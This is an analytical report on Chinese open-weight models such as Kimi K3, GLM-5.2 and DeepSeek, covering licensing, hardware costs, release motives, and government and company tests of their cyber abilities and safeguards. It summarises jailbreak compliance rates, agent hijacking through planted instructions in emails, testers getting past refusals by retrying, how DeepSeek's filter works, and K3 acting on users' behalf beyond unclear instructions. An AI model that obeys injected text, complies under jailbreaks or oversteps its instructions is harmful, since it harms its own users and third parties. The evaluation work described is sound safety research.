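By late August Moonshot was negotiating with the three largest American cloud companies. It wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The same people said the talks were at an early stage and that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has also announced a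 revenue-sharing deal without disclosing the split.

Even a signed agreement may be hard to enforce. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the host would count the tokens that determine what it owes. Moonshot would need a way to audit that count, but customers would want assurance that a Chinese company could not see their prompts.

Published revenue figures do not show how much the licence has brought in. DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026), a machine-written news brief, says that annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in August and that Moonshot aims for $2 billion by the end of the year. A week earlier, the headline of TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* gave a figure of $300 million. The two outlets may be describing different months, since DoNews also reports growth of more than 230% since June, which implies about $300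 million that month. Neither outlet's figure separates payments by hosts from Moonshot's own sales.

Washington could also try to block the hosting agreements. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a model as a transfer of information, which would be exempt from some government powers. Interconnected argues that a contract with Moonshot would fall more clearly within rules on transactions with foreign companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. A blacklisting could cut off American hosting revenue, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

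The licence does much less to prevent misuse. It requires users to comply with the law, but it lets them modify the model freely and does not require hosts to filter requests or monitor customers. Moonshot also disclaims liability for damages. It can sue a large cloud company over unpaid fees, but it has no practical way to find an anonymous user who runs K3 privately.

### Who has enough memory to run K3

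Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in 4-bit form. A first estimate of the memory they need is:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026), a guide to running K3 on AMD chips, gives the technical details that account for the difference. K3 has 896 selectable experts in each of 92 layers, and each expert has about 33 million weights. Together, the experts have 2.72 trillion weights, or 98% of the model. Every group of 32 expert weights shares an 8-bit scale, which raises the average from 4 to 4.25 bits per weight and brings the experts' total size to 1,446 gigabytes. The other weights, most of which use 16 bits, including those for attention, add about 114 gigabytes.

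For each token, K3 uses only 16 of a layer's 896 selectable experts and about 103 billion weights in all, less than 4% of the model. But a host has to keep every expert loaded, because the next token may need different ones.

| Hardware | Total memory | Room for the 1,561 GB of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H200s (141 GB each) | 1,128 GB | No |
| Two such servers | 2,256 GB | Yes, with 695 GB left |
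| One server with eight AMD MI355Xs (about 309 GB each) | 2,474 GB | Yes, with 913 GB left |

The remaining memory holds the KV cache and other working data. Moonshot kept the cache small by having 69 of K3's 93 layers store a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of an entry for every token. According to AMD's figures, the cache entries for a million-token text take up about 14.5 gigabytes on each of its eight chips. If all 93 layers stored such entries, they would take up about 56 gigabytes per chip.

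A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 ran on two servers with eight H200s each. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes per chip. With a single request, K3 produced 16.8 tokens per second. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens per second in total, because the chips could load weights once and use them for many requests.

This makes small-scale private use expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, 16 chips cost $32 an hour. One user generating text continuously would pay about $530 per million tokens, and 54 users sharing the servers would pay about $60 per million. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. The setup was far from optimal, and newer chips that calculate directly with 4-bit numbers would do better. But commercial hosts also have much larger systems. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, and NVIDIA's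 instructions include a configuration with 32 H200s.

Cloud providers, governments, large companies and some universities can therefore run K3 on their own hardware. Nearly everyone else must rent. Most will buy access from a host, but others can rent bare servers and load the weights themselves. At the same assumed price, 16 H200s would cost $768 for a day. The user who tested them had to fix several technical problems and give up on one serving program, so the task also takes skill. Still, a small criminal group could afford the rental, which weakens the Zhipu engineer's argument that a lack of compute protects against misuse of the largest models.

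### The joint British and American test

On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, two government testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether K3 could attack a simulated company network and how well it could develop exploits, which use a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend.

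The exploit test used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate steps such as triggering a crash or gaining control over parts of the browser's memory. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target.

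The network test, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. The model starts with access to the network, then has to steal credentials, move between machines and finally extract data. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. They compared K3 with leading American models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

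| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Average progress in the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. According to TechInformed, later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean K3 did half the work.

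Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. The testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At Moonshot's API prices, that many tokens would cost $30 if all of them were repeated input that Moonshot had cached, or $1,500 if all of them were output. Software agents mostly reread their own earlier work, so the cost is probably much closer to $30.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had a built-in route for the attacker and no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to test K3 more broadly once the weights were public.

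K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the tests. The testers got this help without retraining the model, whose weights were not yet available to download. They had tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Those safeguards are on in the public versions, so an ordinary customer might get much less help than you would expect from the models' scores. For a would-be attacker, K3 may therefore be closer to its American rivals than it appears in the table.

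In the limitations section of its launch announcement, Moonshot describes a different safety problem, which is that K3 can be excessively proactive and make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises writing stricter instructions, which leaves the problem to whoever runs the model.

The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own servers and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was particularly good at adapting known attack techniques and recovering from failed attempts. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, which requires finding flaws in real software, but completed nothing. Like the government tests, these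 results suggest that K3 was better at combining familiar techniques into a long attack than at the hardest work on software flaws.

Distillation might explain this weakness. American officials, including Kratsios, have accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. The Decoder suggests that such outputs would contain plenty of programming but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block requests for it. K3 could then have learned most of Fable's general skills without its ability to develop exploits. But the filters should also have kept network attacks out of the training data, and K3 did relatively better at those. K3 may instead have had less training on difficult exploit tasks. The test results fit the distillation theory but are little evidence that Moonshot copied Claude.

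Moonshot paid more attention to hacking ability in its next flagship release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking data before publishing the model's weights. The weights were available by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

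## Zhipu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta: does less compute mean more open releases?

DeepSeek and Moonshot are both short of chips and both publish their best models, but they are too few and too similar for us to conclude that the shortage is the cause. A better test would compare them with developers that have more chips and with developers that have changed their release policy. If scarcity leads to open releases, companies with plenty of compute should mostly keep their models closed, and a company that acquires more chips should publish less.

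### Who publishes what

Few of these companies disclose how many chips they have, so the table describes their compute only roughly. The last column gives the developer's stated reason, or an analyst's if the developer hasn't given one.

| Developer | Compute | Publishes | Keeps closed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Small, with no cloud business | Flagships from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3 | Its 2024 flagship; GLM-5.4 at launch | Foreign companies avoid its API, and fame brings business |
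| Alibaba | The largest in China | Most Qwen models; in July 2026 it decided to add Qwen 3.8 Max | Qwen 3 Max, Qwen 3.7 Max | Open models bring customers to its cloud |
| ByteDance | Large for China | Some other models | Doubao | It leads Chinese API sales |
| Mistral (France) | Small, but free of export controls | Mistral Large 3 | Its first Large model, in 2024 | Developers can adapt the models |
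| Meta | Among the largest in the world | Llama and other open models | Reportedly its next flagship, as of early 2026 | Selling access to models is not its main business |
| Google | Among the largest in the world | Gemma, a family of smaller models | Gemini | Charging for access pays for training |
| OpenAI | Among the largest in the world | gpt-oss, two smaller models | Its GPT flagships | Charging for access pays for training |

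These policies fit the scarcity account fairly well. Zhipu and Mistral publish large models, while OpenAI and Google keep their best ones closed. But this pattern appeared only in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. In 2024, Zhipu and Moonshot kept their flagships closed, although American export controls had been in force since 2022, and Meta published Llama 3.1 405B despite having far more chips than either company.

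The chip shortage may also have worsened in 2025. The US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April, and Stanford HAI dates the release of Moonshot's K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 to July. The dates alone therefore cannot separate the effect of R1 from that of scarcer chips.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, rejects the scarcity explanation. They argue that if companies published models to avoid the cost of serving them, those with the least compute would be the most open. Yet Alibaba has the most chips in China and publishes the most models, while several smaller companies tried to sell closed models first. Meta, which was not short of chips, and Nvidia, which designs them, have also published models.

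Their comparison leaves out ByteDance, which has a lot of compute and keeps its Doubao models closed, a pattern that fits the scarcity account. And Alibaba is rich in chips only by Chinese standards, since all Chinese companies together own such a small share of the world's AI compute.

Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that Chinese cloud companies have more inference compute than they can use. The analysis they cite dates from June 2025, a year before Moonshot had to turn subscribers away. More recently, KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* reports that customers tried to reserve Zhipu's inference compute when it launched GLM-5.3, because they remembered the scramble for Kimi K3. Cloud companies could have older chips sitting idle while a start-up struggles to meet sudden demand for a very large model. Some developers do lack the compute to serve their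 models, but Alibaba and Meta must have had other reasons to publish.

### Why Zhipu opened its flagship

Zhipu's change of policy is unusually well documented because Li Zixuan, who runs the company's API business abroad, explained it in an October 2025 interview that appears in Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*. He said R1 had shown Zhipu that a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from its API. In Cheung and Wang's version of the interview, he said a company has to "expand the cake first" before taking its own share.

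Li's other reason was access to the American market. Companies there would not send their data to Zhipu's API, but they might run its model on their own chips or through an American host. If Zhipu kept its weights private, he said, "we'll never have opportunity to join this conversation". Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers, said that in his work at the American research institute Ai2 he could not sign up for a Chinese company's API, but he used several Chinese models to generate training data.

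Fame abroad also helps Zhipu sell at home. Li said the Chinese technology press follows what prominent Americans write about AI, and Chinese companies pay attention to a model's global reputation. Zhipu once neglected foreign users because it expected to sell directly to Chinese businesses.

He did not mention a chip shortage as a reason for publishing. When the interviewers asked about compute, he talked about matching different chips to customers who need different speeds. A company about to seek a stock-market listing had little reason to discuss a shortage, so his silence is only weak evidence that it wasn't a reason. In another interview, AI Proem's *First Chinese LLM to IPO*, he acknowledged a related disadvantage, which is that Zhipu has no cloud service, unlike Alibaba and ByteDance. The model itself therefore has to attract customers, and publishing the weights gets it onto other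 companies' clouds without Zhipu having to build its own.

Publishing its weights makes Zhipu's paid service harder to sell. Customers often ask Li what the service offers that running the free weights does not. He answers that it has faster responses, extra tools such as search, and a flat-rate subscription for programmers. The United States supplied about half of Zhipu's overseas revenue, so some Americans were evidently willing to use a Chinese service. They may mostly have been individual programmers, who do not have to follow a company's rules about where its data goes.

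### Alibaba's dispute over API revenue

Having more chips can give Alibaba a reason to release open weights. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for AI and therefore for the computing that Alibaba sells. Kotasthane and colleagues report that the company's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and they credit much of this to developers who build on Qwen and rent Alibaba's servers. That may overstate the effect, since anyone can run Qwen on a competitor's cloud.

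Alibaba also sells access to its models directly, and free weights compete with those sales. Cheung and Wang, citing Chinese media, describe a disagreement inside the company in January 2026. The technical team wanted to release all the weights, while management cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. If Alibaba had released weights because it could not serve its customers, management would have had little API revenue to protect.

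At first management seemed to be winning. Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed, BestHub lists Qwen 3.6-Plus as available only through an API, and in May 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max. But in July it decided to release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Willison (2026) relays the analyst Ben Thompson's theory that a speech by Xi Jinping may have influenced Alibaba. According to Scientific American, Xi had called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai.

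Competition explains Alibaba's reversal at least as well as limited compute does. Moonshot launched K3 in the same week and promised to publish its weights, which made a closed Qwen model of similar size harder to sell. Alibaba's chip supply probably didn't change enough between May and July to explain the reversal.

AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* uses game theory to explain why Alibaba has not closed its models for good. It argues that two leading developers would both rationally stay closed, but with three, one can always publish its weights to deny profits to the other two, so closed models never become the permanent norm.

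The argument also requires that a company gain something by publishing its weights. Suppose several equally strong developers share $90 million a year from closed models, and any one of them could earn $25 million in other ways by publishing, perhaps from cloud services. With two developers, each would lose $45 million by publishing, and with three, $30 million, so none would publish. With four, each would lose only $22.5 million, so publishing pays. In practice the shares are unequal, and the developer with the smallest share has the least to lose.

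ByteDance has the opposite incentive. Li said it dominates API sales in China, so publishing Doubao would put more revenue at risk than publishing GLM did. Baidu shows that competition can change a company's policy even when it has its own cloud. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Stanford HAI attributes such changes partly to pressure from the success of other companies' open releases.

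### Five rival explanations

Challengers may publish their models because they have little to lose and can force down market leaders' prices. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that "it's the laggards who might do that". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has said that Chinese developers "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". Kotasthane and colleagues quote both remarks in their paper.

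This explanation also fits developers outside China. When Meta released Llama in 2023, it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Mistral has always been much smaller than its American rivals. Another case is Reflection, an Nvidia-backed American company that unveiled an open model in October 2026 to compete with Chinese ones (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

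Recent licence changes also fit the idea that challengers release more openly. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Google and Meta moved their open models to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in 2026, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu made their terms stricter. A shortage of compute doesn't easily explain this, because Google and Meta have the most chips of the five. But their open models had fallen behind the Chinese ones, so they had become the challengers in that part of the market.

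When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Willison noted that it scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By Yang's 2024 reasoning, Moonshot should have been close to keeping such a model for itself, yet it published the weights about two weeks later. Challengers in this sense may be companies with few customers, even if their models are among the best.

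Li attributes Chinese companies' open releases to foreign distrust of Chinese APIs. This explanation has a clear basis because, as Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* points out, customers who use a closed model send their data to the company that runs it. If distrust is the main cause, Chinese companies should publish the models they want to sell abroad and have less reason to publish those they sell at home. Zhipu and ByteDance roughly fit this pattern, but distrust of China cannot explain open releases by Meta or Mistral, which are not Chinese.

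Fame and recruitment matter most to companies that cannot outbid their rivals for staff. Liang Wenfeng has said that publishing earns DeepSeek respect, and Li said large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba get first choice of candidates because they pay more. We would therefore expect start-ups to be more open than large companies, and in China they broadly are. But start-ups also have fewer chips and smaller market shares, which could also explain their openness.

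State encouragement is a weaker explanation for individual decisions. Beijing has promoted open-source AI since at least 2017, but Zhipu's flagship was still closed in 2024 and ByteDance's Doubao remains closed. Stanford HAI finds that the government has mostly created favourable conditions for open-weight developers rather than subsidising them directly, and that DeepSeek received major political recognition only after it published V3. Official support could still make companies reluctant to close models that are already open, but that support may not last. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing might come to consider the strongest models too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

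Finally, Chinese developers may lose little revenue by publishing their weights because customers at home pay so little. Developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026, and Kotasthane and colleagues describe a price war in which releasing weights for free became the normal way to survive. Li said that Chinese companies with strict data rules insisted on running a model on their own chips and asked for DeepSeek, which any contractor could install without paying its developer. But other Chinese companies buy API access, mainly from ByteDance. If low spending is the main reason for open releases, developers should start closing their models as more customers pay for coding agents and similar services.

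### Does publishing make up for weaker training?

Some accounts link openness to a shortage of training compute rather than of chips for serving customers. Luong argues that wide use of open models leads to further development, which helps China stay near the frontier with fewer chips. If so, publishing should help most where training compute is scarce, and even Alibaba's policy would be consistent with a compute shortage.

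In August 2025, a month after Moonshot published K2, Yang said that open release does not improve the base model. He thought it mainly helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2.

Chinese developers learn a great deal from each other's published models and reports, but a company can do this without publishing anything itself. ByteDance can study DeepSeek's attention methods while keeping Doubao closed. Shared learning therefore explains why openness benefits Chinese developers as a group, but it is a much weaker explanation of why any one of them publishes its own work.

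### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different point at which a developer should lose interest in publishing:

| Main reason for publishing | When the developer should become less open |
|---|---|
| Too few chips to serve customers | It can serve everyone who wants to pay |
| Too few chips for training | It can match the largest training runs |
| Being a challenger | It has a large share of the market |
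| Foreign distrust of its API | Foreign companies accept a closed service from it |
| Fame and recruitment | It is well known and can pay top salaries |
| State encouragement | Beijing withdraws its support |
| Low spending at home | Chinese customers pay more for closed models |

These changes rarely happen one at a time. A company that attracts a lot of customers usually also raises money, buys chips and becomes better known. If it then closes its models, several explanations will fit. The most useful cases would be those where one factor changes without the others, such as a developer that suddenly gains chips while its market share stays the same. A large and lasting relaxation of American export controls might produce several such cases.

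Compute scarcity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an open release, so the strongest version of the scarcity claim is wrong. Meta published Llama without being short of compute, and Tencent, which has one of China's largest clouds, published the weights of its Hy4 Preview model in August 2026. Zhipu and Moonshot kept their flagships closed in 2024 despite being short of compute.

A shortage of chips can still encourage open releases indirectly. It makes it harder to build the best model or serve a large market, so a company has less revenue to lose by publishing its weights. On this view, scarcity matters mainly because it helps keep Chinese companies in the position of challengers. More chips would then change their release policies slowly, if at all, and only once those chips had helped them win customers.

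Even this goes somewhat beyond the evidence. There are only about ten relevant companies, and they influence each other's decisions. Zhipu changed course because of DeepSeek, and Baidu did so under pressure from other open releases. With so few companies, and with compute scarcity, small market share and foreign distrust so often occurring together, comparing companies cannot establish what causes open releases.

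### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which makes it an early test of whether money leads a developer to close its models. At first it kept publishing its weights. In June it gave subscribers access to GLM-5.2 and released the weights three days later under the MIT licence.

Zhipu's terms became stricter with GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the new licence closely follows the MIT text but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Moonshot's threshold for K3 is $20 million. Zhipu's clause therefore affects very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft but not small hosts. According to an early October headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Amazon's model-hosting service had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue with Zhipu based on usage.

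Zhipu has also been taking longer to release weights. It held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks, and on 23 November it launched GLM-5.4 for subscribers only. According to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), API access would follow a safety assessment, and Zhipu planned to publish the weights "responsibly". Willison quotes the company as saying it would first complete "necessary safety hardening".

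Safety may well be the real reason for the delay, but a delay also gives Zhipu a period in which nobody else can sell its newest model. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the delay alone which matters more. We would learn more if Zhipu withheld a model with no unusual dangers, or published a dangerous one quickly because a competitor had done so.

The listing is a poor test of what happens when scarcity ends, because Zhipu is still short of chips. In July, Liu and Osawa reported in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that the company was considering designing its own chips as demand for GLM soared. So far, Zhipu has responded to greater demand and new money by charging the largest hosts and delaying the release of its weights, which it still promises to publish.

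### DeepSeek after its autumn funding

DeepSeek may eventually provide a cleaner test. In early October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent, according to Peng, and CNBC's sources said the total could reach $15 billion. It published the weights of an updated V4-Pro in August, soon after offering the model through its API, but that was before the October reports. DeepSeek would also need time to turn the money into working chips, especially under export controls, so it is too early to say whether the funding has changed its release policy.

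Tencent's involvement complicates the test. It publishes its own models and sells cloud computing, so it may put less pressure on DeepSeek to close its models than a purely financial investor would.

Once DeepSeek has enough chips to train a much larger flagship model and serve it widely, the choice to release or withhold its weights will be an important test of whether scarce compute explains the company's openness. Releasing them would be evidence against that explanation, but withholding them would be harder to interpret, because by then DeepSeek may also have more customers to lose and investors who expect a return.

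## DeepSeek and GLM-5.2: how much safety tuning the published models carry

Safety tuning is the only protection that comes with a downloaded model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested how well it works in several Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. In July 2026 it found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better but readily helped to build exploits.

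### DeepSeek under a common jailbreak

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

CAISI tested safeguards with overtly malicious requests that a well-tuned model should refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, which implies that the other two DeepSeek models did no better. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other prohibited uses in 95–100% of tests with public jailbreaks, while American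 models complied in 5–12%. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion article, says that one DeepSeek model complied with every request about hacking or online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, which it could not do with GPT-5 or Opus 4 because their weights are private. The fairest comparison is therefore with gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, but NIST's announcement has no separate result for it. If TechRepublic's range of 5–12% includes gpt-oss, safety tuning in published weights can withstand public jailbreaks without an outside filter.

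The evaluation also covered agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task. CAISI defines hijacking as putting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read. For example, an agent summarising a user's inbox might find an email with instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST gives only the ratio, so the rates could be, for example, 2% and 24%, or 8% and 96%.

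A jailbroken model helps its user harm other people, whereas a hijacked agent harms its own user. Developers can reduce both problems in post-training by teaching a model which requests to refuse and which instructions to ignore.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The department had a political interest in the result, so the findings are worth checking against other evidence, some of the best of which comes from DeepSeek.

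### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

In the same month, DeepSeek published its own safety tests in a supplement to the R1 paper in Nature. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. DeepSeek tested the same weights with and without the filter that protects its hosted service.

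The filter first checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the service should withdraw the answer. The standards prohibit help with weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, among many other things.

For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak test, it combined questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The table shows the share of unsafe answers. The results for other companies' models reflect any filters those companies applied.

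| Model | Protection | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights and filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Weights and filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | As OpenAI served it | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As Anthropic served it | 10.7% | 26.2% |
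| GPT-4o | As OpenAI served it | 22.0% | 30.4% |

Under jailbreaks, R1's weights alone gave unsafe answers about seven times as often as o1. With DeepSeek's filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than o1. A safety test of either the downloaded weights or DeepSeek's app is therefore a poor guide to the safety of the other. DeepSeek advised companies that host R1 to add a similar filter.

The filtered version of R1 got good results partly by refusing so many requests (87.3% with jailbreaks). DeepSeek also designed both the filter and the questions, so attacks it had not anticipated might work better. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, but that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor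 still worked unchanged. FAR.AI says anyone with API access could use it, so at least some hosted versions were vulnerable too.

The difference between V3 and R1 is more informative about safety tuning. They share a base model, and neither had a filter in the weights-only tests, yet jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. The cause must lie in post-training. R1's reinforcement learning focused on skills such as mathematics and programming, although DeepSeek also included 12,000 questions, about 8% of the total, meant to make the model less harmful.

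Under jailbreaks, V3's weights alone did only slightly worse than GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, did about as well as GPT-4o, with 29.7% unsafe answers, so Chinese models varied in how well they resisted jailbreaks. DeepSeek's figure of 85.9% for R1 broadly supports CAISI's 94% for R1-0528, even though the two organisations used different questions.

R1 also writes out its reasoning, which can contain harmful details even when the final answer is harmless. On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, R1's weights alone scored 35 out of 100 when DeepSeek included the reasoning and 58 when the reasoning was hidden. These scores exaggerate the danger, since DeepSeek found that R1 lost many points for reproducing copyrighted material such as song lyrics. But *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the security company Superagent wrote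 for the cloud provider Ubicloud, also identifies exposed reasoning as one reason those three open-weight models did worse than Claude Opus 4.8. A company that hosts a model can hide its reasoning from customers, but someone who runs the weights can read all of it.

### GLM-5.2 refuses stated malice but not exploit work

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu released it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports very different results across several kinds of safeguard.

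CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, including sabotage, writing malicious code and evading common defences. Each request clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI tried the requests directly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal could still get less useful help.

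By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark CAISI later used on Kimi K3. The model could send up to 300 messages per task. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks had no overtly malicious framing, and a security researcher might want the same work done. But a criminal can also leave out the purpose, so safety tuning that depends on stated intentions offers little protection against careful attackers.

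GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much these weaker refusals would help an attacker.

CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Zhipu had evidently made progress on a problem that badly affected DeepSeek's models a year earlier, although CAISI did not run the two evaluations under identical conditions.

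The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Dual-use tasks involve knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

SaferAI's and CAISI's hacking results seem to conflict because the two organisations tested different things. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose but never refused its exploit tasks. SaferAI's tasks appear to have been closer to the exploit tasks. The biology results probably differ for a similar reason. CAISI chose questions for their sensitivity, while many dual-use tasks look like ordinary laboratory work.

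UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, usually ones involving reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent exploit work either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64–100% of simulated tests.

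### How much the American filters contribute

In its safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on. It ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone would at home or on a rented server. This is a sensible way to compare what an attacker would face in practice, but it cannot show whether American developers put more safety tuning into their weights, because a filter may have stopped requests that the model itself would have answered. CAISI did not test Zhipu's own service, which may have filters too.

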